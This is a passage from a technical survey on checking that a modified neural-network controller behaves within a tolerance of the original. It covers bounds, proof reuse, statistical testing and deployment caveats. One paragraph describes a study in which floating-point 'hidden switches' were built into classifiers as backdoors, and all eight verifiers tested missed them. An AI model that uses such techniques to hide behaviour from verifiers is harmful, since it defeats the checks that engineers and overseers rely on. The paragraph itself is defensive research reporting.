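Kᵤ is the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to the action, r is the rate of contraction, and χ is an upper limit on the ratio between the metric's largest and smallest values. A very uneven metric has a large χ, which weakens the bound. If the controller error also grows in proportion to the distance between the trajectories, r must be replaced by a smaller rate, and the bound holds only if that rate is positive.

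*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), a tutorial, compares this with what one can prove from a Lipschitz constant alone. It shows that the Lipschitz bound grows exponentially with time, while a contracting loop keeps the deviation in a tube of limited width. Suppose the controller error changes the speed at which the state moves by at most 0.1. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the Lipschitz bound is about 2,200 at time 10. With a contraction rate of 1 and χ = 1, the contraction bound never exceeds 0.1. *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability* (2021) also finds that the Lipschitz bound grows exponentially, and considers it no longer useful over long times.

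Tsukamoto and colleagues assume a limit on the controller error and argue that training can support this assumption empirically. For two ReLU networks, the equivalence checks described earlier could prove that the limit holds. The tutorial also gives a way to bound the error when both controllers have known Lipschitz constants. For example, if both constants are 1, every input in the region lies within 0.01 of a sample, and the largest error on the samples is 0.05, then the error anywhere in the region is at most 0.05 + (1 + 1) × 0.01 = 0.07.

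Finding a contraction metric is often the hardest part. Tsukamoto and colleagues search for one by convex optimization and then train a neural network to reproduce it. They design the contracting controller along with the metric, whereas an engineer with an existing neural controller would have to prove that its closed loop is contracting. Some good controllers don't produce a contracting loop. For example, if a robot passes an obstacle on the left from one starting point and on the right from a nearby one, its trajectories have to separate.

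The trajectories must again stay in the region where the assumptions hold. *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis* (2025) states this condition explicitly for a related problem, in which a contracting neural model approximates an unknown plant. The paper shows that if trajectories from a set of starting states never leave the region, the real system converges to a neighbourhood of its equilibrium. The model's error determines the size of this neighbourhood.

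### Simulation relations

Another way to get a limit for all time is to find a set of state pairs that the two loops can never leave. In the example with u = −0.5x, all pairs of states at most 2ε apart form such a set, because after one step they are still at most 0.5 × 2ε + ε = 2ε apart. Two loops that start in the same state therefore stay within 2ε of each other. This set is an approximate bisimulation of the two closed loops, even though the controllers' outputs may differ by up to 2ε at any step.

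In *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use a one-sided version to move a controller from a source system to a target system. An approximate simulation relation pairs source states with target states whose outputs differ by at most ε. Here, "output" means what an observer sees of a system, not a controller's action. For every action in the source system, the target must have an action that leads to another related pair. An interface function calculates the target's action. Any controller designed for the source then works on the target through the interface, and the two systems' outputs stay within ε of each other for all time.

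Nadali and colleagues train one neural network to represent the relation and another to represent the interface. They state conditions that ensure the trained networks give a valid guarantee, so they don't need to verify the networks separately afterwards. The method requires only the two systems' Lipschitz constants and a simulator of each system. If the constants are unknown, they suggest estimating them from samples, but an estimate that is too low would invalidate the proof. Nadali and colleagues test the method on a vehicle and a double inverted pendulum.

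This method addresses a different problem from checking a changed controller. The interface can use any action that keeps the target close to the source, while a retrained controller's actions are already fixed. If the plant is unchanged, the best interface copies the old controller's action, and the relation provides no information about the new controller. The method is more useful when the plant changes, for example when engineers move a trusted controller to a heavier vehicle.

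For two given closed loops, the engineer has to find a suitable set of pairs and prove that the loops cannot leave it. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, consider this extremely difficult for complex models. It also requires full knowledge of the dynamics, so it cannot be used when one of the systems is a physical component without a model.

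### Staying close to a trusted loop

In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2022) compare a control loop that uses a neural controller with a reference loop that uses a trusted, conventional one. They analyse the difference between the two loops as a system in its own right. This difference starts at zero because both loops start in the same state.

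Let π be the neural controller, π* the reference controller, and y and ŷ the plant outputs they read. Zenati and colleagues split the difference between their actions into two parts:

π(y) − π*(ŷ) = [π(y) − π(ŷ)] + [π(ŷ) − π*(ŷ)].

The first part depends on how far the loops have separated. By the mean value theorem, it equals y − ŷ multiplied by a matrix of the neural controller's slopes. The slopes keep their signs, so the analysis can account for the controller's stabilising effect. In the example with u = −0.5x, this would give the correct factor of 0.5 instead of 1.5.

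The second part is the difference between the two controllers on the reference trajectory, so its limit has to hold only for values that the reference loop produces, not over a whole region. The slopes must cover a wider range because they are taken at points between y and ŷ.

The plant in the neural loop may also contain delays, nonlinearities or dynamics missing from the model. Zenati and colleagues treat these as an uncertain part of the plant and describe it with integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities that its input and output signals must satisfy over time. For example, if the uncertain part's output is at most a tenth the size of its input, the time integral of its squared output is at most 1% of the integral of its squared input. A proof based on this inequality covers every uncertainty that satisfies it. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy for the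 difference between the loops, to show that the difference stays bounded.

The result is a worst case for two measures. The relative integral square error, or RISE, is

RISE = ‖y − ŷ‖₂ / √(‖y‖₂² + ‖ŷ‖₂²),

where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of a signal's squared size integrated over time. The second measure, SSE, replaces the numerator with the largest deviation at any moment.

RISE can be small even when the output briefly deviates by a large amount. Suppose the reference output is 1 for 100 seconds, and the neural loop's output is also 1 except for one second when it is 2. RISE is only about 0.07. SSE has the same value, even though its numerator is the peak deviation of 1. To compare SSE with a safety margin α, an engineer has to multiply it by the denominator, about 14 in this case.

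Zenati and colleagues test the approach on a one-joint robot arm and on guidance and control for an Apollo lander. Their reference is a conventional controller, but a verified neural network could replace it, since the formula uses only the reference's actions along its own trajectory. The new controller has to be differentiable, though, and a ReLU network has kinks, so the mean value theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

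### Allowing for time shifts

All the bounds so far compare the two loops at the same moment, which can make a harmless delay look serious. Suppose a changed controller performs the same landing as the original but starts 0.1 seconds later. While both rockets are falling at 40 units per second, their heights differ by 4, although they pass through the same states.

Deshmukh and colleagues measure the distance between trajectories with the Skorokhod metric. They stretch or compress the time axis of one trajectory to match the other, continuously and without changing the order of events. For each way of doing this, they take the larger of the greatest time shift and the greatest remaining difference in values. The Skorokhod distance is the smallest of these results. For the delayed landing, with both rockets at rest before and after the manoeuvre, this distance is at most 0.1. Time and position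 have different units, so the engineer has to decide how many metres count as much as one second.

The (τ, ε)-closeness described earlier also tolerates delays but does not require events to occur in the same order. If the original controller opens a valve briefly once and the new one opens it twice in quick succession, the two signals can be (τ, ε)-close even for a very small ε, because each moment in one signal has a counterpart nearby in the other. The Skorokhod distance between them, however, is at least half the height of a pulse, because no stretching of time can turn one pulse into two. Whether two signals count as (τ, ε)-close also depends on the chosen margins. In an example by Mohaqeqi and Mousavi with τ fixed at 0.8, two temperature curves are close for ε = 1 but not for ε = 0.4.

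Either measure works for the margin test if the unsafe states don't change over time. Every state of the new loop is close to some state that the old loop visits at about the same time, so the new loop avoids the unsafe states if the old loop stays far enough from them. With a moving obstacle, a delay of 0.1 seconds can cause a collision, so the test has to account for the delay.

Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that if the old trajectory meets a more general requirement, a new trajectory close to it meets a relaxed version. For example, if the rocket comes within 1 metre of the ground in 10 seconds under the old controller, and the Skorokhod distance between the two trajectories is 0.2, it comes within 1.2 metres in 10.2 seconds under the new controller.

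One way to estimate the distance between two systems is to simulate both with the same input and search for an input that makes their trajectories as different as possible. The search can try only a limited number of inputs, so the largest distance it finds is a lower bound on the real one. In one case study, two models that differed only in their numerical solver deviated enough to violate a requirement on settling time. Tests of a changed controller should therefore use the same solver for the original and changed loops, or the solver may cause part of the measured difference.

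When noise affects the plant, two runs with the same controller can differ. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares probabilities instead of individual trajectories. It uses a family of requirements, such as "the car settles in its lane within t seconds" for every t. Two systems conform if, for each requirement, their probabilities of meeting it differ by less than a chosen amount. A statistical test on random runs decides whether the systems conform, at a chosen confidence level.

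Wang and colleagues used this test to compare a model predictive controller for lane keeping with neural networks of different sizes. The larger networks conformed to the original in settling time, but a small network could fail to. The test works without a model of the dynamics and for networks of any size.

Its guarantee is weaker than a bound on trajectories. If the old controller fails in 0.1% of runs and c is 5%, the new one may fail in almost 5.1% of runs and still conform. Even if both controllers fail equally often, they may fail under different conditions, so a driver who knows when the old controller tends to fail may not be prepared for the new one's failures.

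## When the check fails or runs out of time

An equivalence check that produces no proof can end in a real counterexample, a spurious counterexample caused by loose bounds, or a timeout. The engineer's next steps depend on which of these occurred.

### A real counterexample

The first step is always to replay the counterexample on the deployed software. If the violation is real, a faster computer or a different verifier will not change the result.

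When a check fails, the new controller may still be safe. It may even be better than the original, since an improved controller has to differ from the original somewhere. The previous section described two rocket controllers whose thrusts always differ by 2. One approaches the ground, and the other ends up hovering at a height of 4. If engineers retrain the hovering controller until it behaves like the other one, they remove the fault, but every check with a tolerance below 2 fails and every state is a counterexample.

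The next step is to find out whether the loop can reach the state in the counterexample. Sometimes a short calculation is enough. Suppose the rocket starts at position 60 and velocity 40, its thrust always lies between 0 and 10, and the counterexample is the state (60, 5). Each step lowers the velocity by at most 1, so slowing down to 5 takes at least 35 steps. In that time the rocket falls by at least 0.001 × (40 + 39 + ... + 6), or about 0.8, so no controller can bring it to position 60 with a velocity of 5.

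For less obvious cases, Everett, Habibi and How (*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, 2021) compute sets that are guaranteed to contain every state a linear plant can reach at each step, even with bounded noise. They enclose the controller between two linear functions of its input and solve linear programs to find the extreme next states. Some earlier methods assumed that the controller could output its highest or lowest value in every state, which made the sets much too large. Dividing the starting states into smaller parts tightens the sets further, and Everett and colleagues report that this gives bounds ten times tighter than those of a leading earlier method, in half the time.

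If the reachable sets exclude the counterexample at every step, the engineer can remove the unreachable part of the region and check the rest. Removing only that input is not enough, because nearby inputs usually violate the tolerance too. A conformance counterexample is a pair of states, and it matters only if the two loops can reach them at the same step. If the new loop's reachable sets also avoid every unsafe state, the new loop is safe for those steps, and the engineer no longer needs to prove equivalence.

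If the loop can reach the counterexample, the engineer can raise ε as far as safety allows, for example by repeating the margin test. The new ε must exceed the difference at the counterexample. It may have to be even larger, because a verifier stops at the first violation it finds, which may not be the largest.

A single ε for the whole region is often the wrong requirement when engineers changed the controller on purpose. If they retrained it to brake better below a height of 5, they can split the region at that height. They then require a small ε above 5 and directly verify the new controller's safety below 5.

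### A spurious counterexample

Incomplete verifiers, such as SABRE by Fukuda and colleagues, may return spurious counterexamples. If replaying a counterexample on the controllers shows no violation, the claim is still neither proved nor disproved. Running the controllers on nearby inputs as well may reveal a real violation.

If an input doesn't violate the tolerance, there is no need to test whether the loop can reach it, so the next step is to split the region. For the small network and its noisy copy with inputs from 0 to 1, the layer-by-layer bound is 1.34, which is too loose to prove a tolerance of 1.3. If we cut the range of x₁ in half and repeat the calculation, the bounds for the two halves are about 1.04 and 1.25, both low enough to prove the tolerance.

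A well-chosen split can make many later splits unnecessary. SABRE estimates in advance how much each possible split would tighten the final bound, and Fukuda and colleagues found that this works better than choosing at random.

If splitting takes too long, the engineer can raise ε to the bound the tool has already proved, provided the plant can tolerate that much deviation. In the example, a tolerance of 1.34 needs no splits. Otherwise, the next step is to switch to a complete verifier or one with tighter bounds.

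### A timeout

A timeout leaves no counterexample to replay, but the partial results can still be useful. Suppose a tool has divided the region into 100 boxes and proved that the two controllers agree within the tolerance on 93 of them. Those proofs remain valid. The engineer can test whether the loop ever enters the other seven boxes, run both controllers on samples from them, and split only those boxes further. This works only if the tool reports which boxes it left unproved.

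Earlier results can be reused when ε is raised, because a case proved for ε = 0.1 also holds for ε = 0.2, as well as for any smaller region within the original one. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies a similar idea to a series of robustness checks on one network. Its method saves the cases in which one search ended and starts the next search from them.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of neuron states that the verifier has ruled out, and a solver for logical formulas uses them to skip branches in later checks. The engineer can reuse these combinations after raising ε or shrinking the region, but not after lowering ε or changing the weights, because a combination that was ruled out may then contain a violation.

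If the plant cannot tolerate a larger ε, a different verifier may still succeed, such as a differential tool if the new controller is a lightly changed copy, or path enumeration if the controllers are dissimilar and have few inputs.

### Replaying the old proof

An engineer who cannot prove equivalence can verify the new controller's safety directly. The work done on the old controller can make this faster.

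IVAN, the tool by Ugare and colleagues, starts from a record of how a verifier proved the same property for the old network. The record is a tree whose root is the whole problem. Each split on a neuron adds two branches, and the leaves are the cases that the verifier proved without another split. Together, the leaves cover every possible input for any network with the same architecture. If the verifier can prove all of them for the new network, the property holds. If it cannot prove a leaf, it splits that case further, so the method remains sound and complete.

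In a small example by Ugare and colleagues, the old tree has nine cases, of which the verifier split four and proved five. Verifying the new network from scratch takes nine calculations again, while starting from the five proved cases takes five. IVAN reduces this to three by first removing splits that helped little.

IVAN measures how much each split improved the verifier's bound, using the branch that improved less. If the improvement is too small, IVAN deletes the split and keeps only one of the two branches below it. It also averages the improvements for each neuron and uses the averages to choose any new splits.

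For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree is sufficient if

‖E‖ ≤ m/(‖C‖·s).

‖E‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, m is the smallest margin by which the leaves satisfy the property, C contains the property's coefficients, and s is the largest Euclidean norm of the signals entering the layer. With m = 0.5, ‖C‖ = 1 and s = 10, the limit on ‖E‖ is 0.05. If the layer has 100 weights and each changes by p, ‖E‖ is 10p, so p can be up to 0.005.

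Ugare and colleagues measured how the speedup depends on the change for five image classifiers:

| Change | IVAN's speedup over starting from scratch |
|---|---|
| rounding to 16 bits | 1.87 to 4.43 |
| rounding to 8 bits | 1.25 to 2.02 |
| random changes of 2% to every weight | 1.29 to 1.97 |
| random changes of 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 |
| random changes of 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 |

A value below 1 means IVAN was slower. After large changes, the old splits no longer suit the new network. On the collision-avoidance networks, which resemble controllers more closely, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast after rounding to 16 bits and 3.1 times as fast after rounding to 8 bits.

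Hard problems benefit most. In one case, IVAN reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. On 83 easier problems from the same test, it gained little, but it needed only 16 seconds for all of them.

For a linear plant, we can extend such a proof from the network to the loop by adding a final layer that computes the next state Ax + BK(x), with identity neurons to carry x forward. We then need to prove that for every state in a chosen safe set, the next state is also in the set. If the verifier saved its tree for the old controller, IVAN's method should apply to the new one, although Ugare and colleagues did not test it on loops. They suggest using it to speed up differential verification of several changed copies of one network.

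### Looking for counterexamples first

IVAN checks the leaves without considering which are likely to contain a violation. The method in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the most suspicious cases, because a verifier can stop as soon as it finds a real counterexample.

The tool Olive estimates how likely a case is to contain a real counterexample from the case's depth in the tree and the verifier's bound. Deeper cases involve more splits and less approximation, so a counterexample found there is more likely to be real. A violation is also more likely when the bound is further below zero. One version of Olive always takes the deepest case and uses the bound to break ties. The other balances the two criteria and tries cases it has visited less often, in case the old tree is a poor guide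 to the new network.

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 problems with pruned or rounded image classifiers. Olive was on average 1.7 to 36 times as fast as starting from scratch, depending on the network and the change, compared with 1.6 to 3.6 times for IVAN. Olive's advantage over IVAN came mainly from problems with a real violation. When the property held, both tools had to check every leaf and took about the same time. Zhang and colleagues chose problems on which the old proof needed many splits, so easy problems would gain less.

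Pruning slightly more weights can make reusing an earlier search much slower than starting a fresh one. On two networks that classify small colour photographs, Olive and IVAN were 1.7 to 3.4 times as fast as a fresh search when up to 3% of the weights had been pruned. At 7%, they took about 8 to 14 times as long. The limit varies between networks, and both tools still saved time on digit networks with 12% of their weights pruned. An engineer could run a fresh search alongside the reused one and take the result of whichever finishes first.

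*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) points out that reusing an old proof also requires the two networks to have the same architecture. This rules out reuse for a distilled student. But that paper and *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) show that a verifier can order cases in a similar way without an old proof.

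### Reusing intermediate bounds

Other methods reuse what the old proof established about the values inside the network. Suppose we want to prove that the small network's output never exceeds 5 for inputs from 0 to 1. We can choose a box in which h₁ is at most 1.2 and h₂ at most 2.2. The old last layer gives at most 3 × 1.2 + 0.5 = 4.1 on this box. The noisy copy's hidden values also stay inside the box, and its last layer gives at most 3.1 × 1.2 + 0.6 = 4.32, so the property still holds. If only the first layer had changed, we would not have to check the last layer again.

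*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) reuses earlier interval calculations. According to Ugare and colleagues, the method covers fully connected networks and properties defined on the last linear layer of the updated network.

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier work by members of the same group, adapts shapes stored from one network's proof to approximate versions of that network. This should help most when many input regions lead into the same shape, because the verifier then analyses the later layers only once. The method works with incomplete verifiers and a few kinds of image change, such as altering a small patch or rotating the picture. IVAN suits a controller with a general safety property better.

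### Training the new controller to stay close

Engineers can make a failed check less likely by including closeness in the training objective. One option is to minimize

task loss + λ · average of max(0, |K_new(x) − K_old(x)| − ε′)

over a sample of states x. The penalty is zero as long as the controllers differ by at most ε′. If the old thrust is 2, the new one is 2.7 and ε′ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.2. It makes sense to set ε′ somewhat below the tolerance ε, because the controllers may differ more between the samples. The engineers can leave out states in which the old controller is known to be faulty.

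The penalty doesn't prove anything, so the trained controller still needs a check. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineers can add it to the training states and train again. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this cycle when training neural networks to certify that disturbances do not grow as they pass along a line of vehicles or drones.

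Another option is to limit how far each weight can move from its original value during training. After each training step, the engineers bring any weight that has moved more than p back to the limit. If they have already proved that every network with weights within p of the original's stays within ε of the original, the new controller needs no further equivalence check. But this can leave little room for learning. In the four-layer network from the section on weight changes, a tolerance of 1 allows each weight to move by only 0.012.

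It is also possible to guarantee closeness without any special training, by running both controllers and limiting the new one's action:

u = min(max(K_new(x), K_old(x) − ε), K_old(x) + ε).

If the old network outputs a thrust of 2, the new one outputs 2.7, and ε = 0.5, the rocket receives 2.5, because the combined controller limits the new output to within ε of the old one. This makes the combined controller ε-equivalent to the old one whatever the new network outputs. However, the hardware has to store and run both networks, which defeats the purpose of pruning or rounding. The limit also blocks any repair that needs to change the output by more than ε.

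### Random tests with a stated confidence

If no proof is within reach, random tests can still limit how often the new controller fails. Suppose a failure is a run in which the loop reaches an unsafe state, and the true failure rate is θ. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − θ)ⁿ. To claim with confidence c that the failure rate is below θ, the engineer needs this probability to be at most 1 − c, so

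n ≥ ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − θ).

The required numbers of runs are:

| Failure rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Ruling out a failure rate of θ or higher at 95% confidence takes about 3/θ runs without a failure, or about three million runs for a rate of one in a million. A larger network makes each run slower but does not change how many runs are needed. For a rate of one in a thousand, the requirement is 2,995 runs. If each run is a rocket landing with 1,500 control actions, that is about 4.5 million actions, which is feasible in simulation.

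The table applies only if every run succeeds. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence while allowing one failure, the engineer needs 4,742 runs instead of 2,995. The engineer has to choose between these plans before testing. Starting with 2,995 runs and extending the test only after a failure gives less than 95% confidence.

Sampling individual states can be misleading. If two controllers differ too much in only 0.01% of the region, 2,995 random states will probably miss the difference. But the loop may spend most of its time in that small part if the plant settles there. Sampling complete runs is better, with starting states and disturbances drawn as they would occur in use.

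The engineer can also run the old controller with the same starting states and disturbances. If the engineer then counts a run as a failure only when the new controller fails and the old one succeeds, the same table gives an upper bound on how often the change makes the outcome worse.

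## What a passed check says about safety in deployment

Suppose a verifier proves that a rocket controller and its pruned copy are ε-equivalent for positions from 0 to 60 and velocities from 0 to 40. Then, if both networks receive the same state, their thrusts differ by at most ε for any state in this region, when computed from the weight files in exact arithmetic. The proof does not cover the rocket's motion or sensors, and both thrusts could be wrong.

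To conclude that the new rocket is safe, an engineer has to take several further steps, each with its own premise:

| Claim | Added premise |
|---|---|
| The exact outputs differ by at most ε | The verifier and its model of the networks are correct |
| The deployed programs' outputs differ by little more than ε | Rounding errors on the deployed hardware are small |
| This holds throughout the flight | Every state the controllers read lies in the checked region |
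| The two trajectories stay close | The plant model, the timing and the sensors match reality |
| The new rocket avoids the unsafe states | The original avoids them by more than the two trajectories can differ |

### Verifier errors and rounding

Verifiers can have bugs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, mention that two well-known verifiers, Reluplex and MIPVerify, occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks. Proving the method correct reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used a proof assistant to check the theory behind a new tool, but the experiments used a separate Python implementation that has no such proof. Running a second verifier based on a different method helps, but a mistake in the merged network would invalidate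 both results.

Most verifiers also model exact real arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both give 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built sums like these into digit classifiers as hidden switches that turn on harmful behaviour. One classifier got 98.11% of test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor with the same software library each time, got 98.11% right when it processed ten images together and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. All eight verifiers in the study missed both the switch that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of operations.

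The study tested robustness, but equivalence checks have the same limitation. In exact arithmetic, a weight file is always equivalent to itself, yet each of these classifiers behaves in opposite ways with the same weights, depending on how the computer runs it.

Such networks are deliberately sabotaged, and rounding does much less harm in ordinary ones. Murray studied three normally trained image classifiers and a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic. For every test image certified as robust, Murray searched for a nearby image that the deployed network classified differently, and found none at the usual distances. Murray found false certificates only for specially constructed inputs and for input changes of about two millionths or less.

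Murray then added a million to the bias of every neuron in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This barely changed the outputs in exact arithmetic, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the rounding errors became about a million times as large. At least 24 of the 9,549 certificates were now false.

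An engineer can add the rounding errors to the tolerance. If rounding moves the original's output by at most r₁ and the new controller's by at most r₂ anywhere in the region, the deployed outputs differ by at most ε + r₁ + r₂. For (L, ε)-conformance, the engineer must also add r₁ and r₂ to ε. A larger L would not help, because rounding can separate two outputs by a fixed amount however close the inputs are.

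r₁ and r₂ are easier to compute if the deployed program always performs its operations in the same order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic then gives valid bounds if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the program. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks as another way to avoid floating-point errors.

Controllers with few inputs allow a simpler solution, based on the method used to analyse collision avoidance in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). The controller rounds the state to a grid before running the network, so the network has finitely many possible inputs. With a grid spacing of 0.1 for both position and velocity, the rocket region has 600 × 400 = 240,000 cells. An engineer can run both controllers on every cell using the deployed hardware and compare the outputs. If the hardware always gives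 the same output for the same input, this test is a proof, and it works for networks of any size. However, the controller cannot respond to differences within a cell, which usually makes it perform slightly worse.

### States outside the region

In the rocket study by Habeeb and colleagues, nearly all training runs started outside the checked region, at velocities of up to 55. A rocket that starts at 55 with a constant thrust of 2 slows by 0.2 per step and takes 75 steps to enter the checked region. No certificate limits how much the controllers differ during those steps. If the other controller applies a thrust of 4, its rocket has slowed to 25 by then. The tolerance applies once both rockets are in the region, but the deviation bound must then include the velocity difference of 15.

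The engineer can extend the region, or have the system test at every step whether the current state lies inside it. For the rocket, this test takes only a few comparisons. If the state leaves the region, a fallback controller can take over, provided the engineer has verified it for states outside the region.

### Plant, timing and sensors

An error in the plant model can invalidate a conclusion about trajectories, but not an ε-equivalence proof, which doesn't use the model. The rocket model, for example, omits gravity. If its units are metres and seconds, gravity would add about 0.01 m/s to the velocity at each step, or nearly 15 m/s over a landing of 1,500 steps, unless the controller compensated. The rocket might then hit the ground too fast under both the original controller and the copy, even if their trajectories stayed close together.

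A change in timing can make a system unstable even if the controller's weights stay the same. Suppose a plant's state x changes at the rate u, and the controller sets u = −1.5x once per second and holds that value until its next action. Each second then multiplies the state by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the state approaches zero. If the same controller acts only every 1.5 seconds, each interval multiplies the state by 1 − 1.5 × 1.5 = −1.25, and the state grows. If it acts every second but uses a reading that is one second old, the state oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 22% per second.

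Engineers often prune or round a network to run it on a different chip, which may change how often the controller acts. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) notes that most analyses of neural control loops assume a fixed time between actions. Acting more often usually improves control, but it makes safety harder to prove because approximation errors build up with each step. An engineer who speeds up a controller may therefore improve control but lose the safety proof.

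Sensor noise does not affect an ε-equivalence result if both controllers receive the same reading and it lies in the region. But on separate flights the readings differ. If a reading can be off by up to s, two controllers in the same true state can receive inputs up to 2s apart, and (L, ε)-conformance allows their outputs to differ by up to 2Ls + ε. With L = 3, s = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this bound is 1.1.

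If the system uses a camera, another neural network may have to estimate the state from the image. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys verification methods, including perception contracts, which limit how far the estimate may be from the true state. Engineers then prove that the control loop is safe for every estimate within the limit. Researchers have used this approach to find ranges of lighting and sun angles in which an automated landing system is safe.

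Network verifiers cannot prove that a camera and its network satisfy the contract, because the contract refers to the true state of the system, which is not an input to the network. Engineers have to test this on images for which they know the true state. If they change only the controller, these tests remain valid as long as the new controller keeps the system in conditions the images cover. They still have to prove that the loop is safe with the new controller.

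### Collisions in the original system

An equivalence check does not establish that the original controller is safe. This matters for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system used in many of the experiments described earlier. Its designers built it around large lookup tables, and researchers later trained 45 networks to replace them, reducing storage from about 2 gigabytes to 5 megabytes. At each decision, the system selects a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. The network then advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict.

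In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analysed the closed loop in ten encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, which involve only five of the 45 networks. The starting positions in each encounter could vary, for example by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet in the other. Two verification tools proved that the aircraft always stay safely apart in these encounters. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that the ten encounters do not cover all possible situations.

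Bak and Tran tried to prove safety over the full operating range, under the favourable assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. They rounded the states to a grid and worked backwards from all possible near-collisions to see whether any could begin with the aircraft far apart.

Bak and Tran usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. When they replayed these cases on the original networks without the grid, the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. In one case, the controlled aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back into danger. Bak and Tran proved the grid version safe when they restricted the controlled aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but they found another near-collision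 at 964 feet per second.

A fully Top-1 equivalent copy would produce the same flight paths, including all these near-collisions. The earlier experiments with pruned, retrained and distilled ACAS Xu networks therefore compared new networks with components of an unsafe system. This doesn't affect their results on speed or tolerance, but passing such a check is not evidence that a network avoids collisions.

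Bak and Tran did not test the lookup tables, so we don't know whether the faults came from the tables or from replacing them with networks. Comparing the networks with the tables over the full range would have revealed the problem if the tables give safe advice in these encounters, but the networks could have passed that comparison if the tables have the same faults.

### Situations that retraining was meant to handle

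Engineers often retrain a controller because it performs badly in situations that were rare or missing in its original training. An equivalence proof does not cover these situations if they lie outside the checked region, and if they lie inside it, the proof limits how much the controller can have improved. Suppose the original outputs a thrust of 2 in a state that requires 5. Any new controller that is ε-equivalent with ε = 0.5 outputs at most 2.5 there, so a passed check proves that most of the error remains.

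Some new situations can't be described by a region of states. If the rocket has to land in strong wind but its controller reads only position and velocity, every state can occur with or without wind. A check over these states can't show how well either controller lands the rocket in the wind.

### Many small updates

When engineers compare each version only with the one before, the tolerances add up. After n updates that each pass with tolerance ε, the checks guarantee only that the controller's output is within nε of the original's, and only for states that were in the checked region every time. The checks alone can't guarantee a tighter bound, because each update could raise the thrust by ε in every state and still pass, for a total change of exactly nε.

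(L, ε)-conformance adds up in the same way. If K₀ and K₁ are (L, ε)-conformant, and so are K₁ and K₂, then

‖K₀(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖K₀(x₁) − K₁(x₁)‖ + ‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ ε + (L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε).

K₀ and K₂ are therefore (L, 2ε)-conformant. After n updates, ε has grown to nε, while L has not changed.

Even a few updates can use up a safety margin. In the earlier rocket plant example, with L = 1, ε = 2 and a margin of 2.5, the safety guarantee covered eight steps. After a second update with the same tolerance, ε is 4 and the guarantee covers five steps, and after ten updates it covers only one.

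When each update is compared only with the version before it, full Top-1 equivalence still ensures that the last version makes the same choice as the first. The confidence-based version from Teuber and colleagues doesn't ensure this. Suppose the threshold is 90%, the original is 95% confident of an advisory, and the first update gives the same advisory with 60% confidence. A second update compared only with the first may then give different advice, because the first update's confidence is below the threshold.

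Comparing every version with the original avoids this, but a deliberate improvement may exceed the tolerance. If it does, the engineers can verify directly that the new closed loop is safe, and then use the new version as the reference for later updates.

### What regulators ask about a change

Aviation rules classify changes by their effect on the aircraft. Under section 21.93 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations, a change to an approved design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Other changes are generally major. The European rule is similar, and neither is specific to neural networks. A small proven ε supports the argument that a change is minor, but the engineer also has to show how a difference of that size affects the flight.

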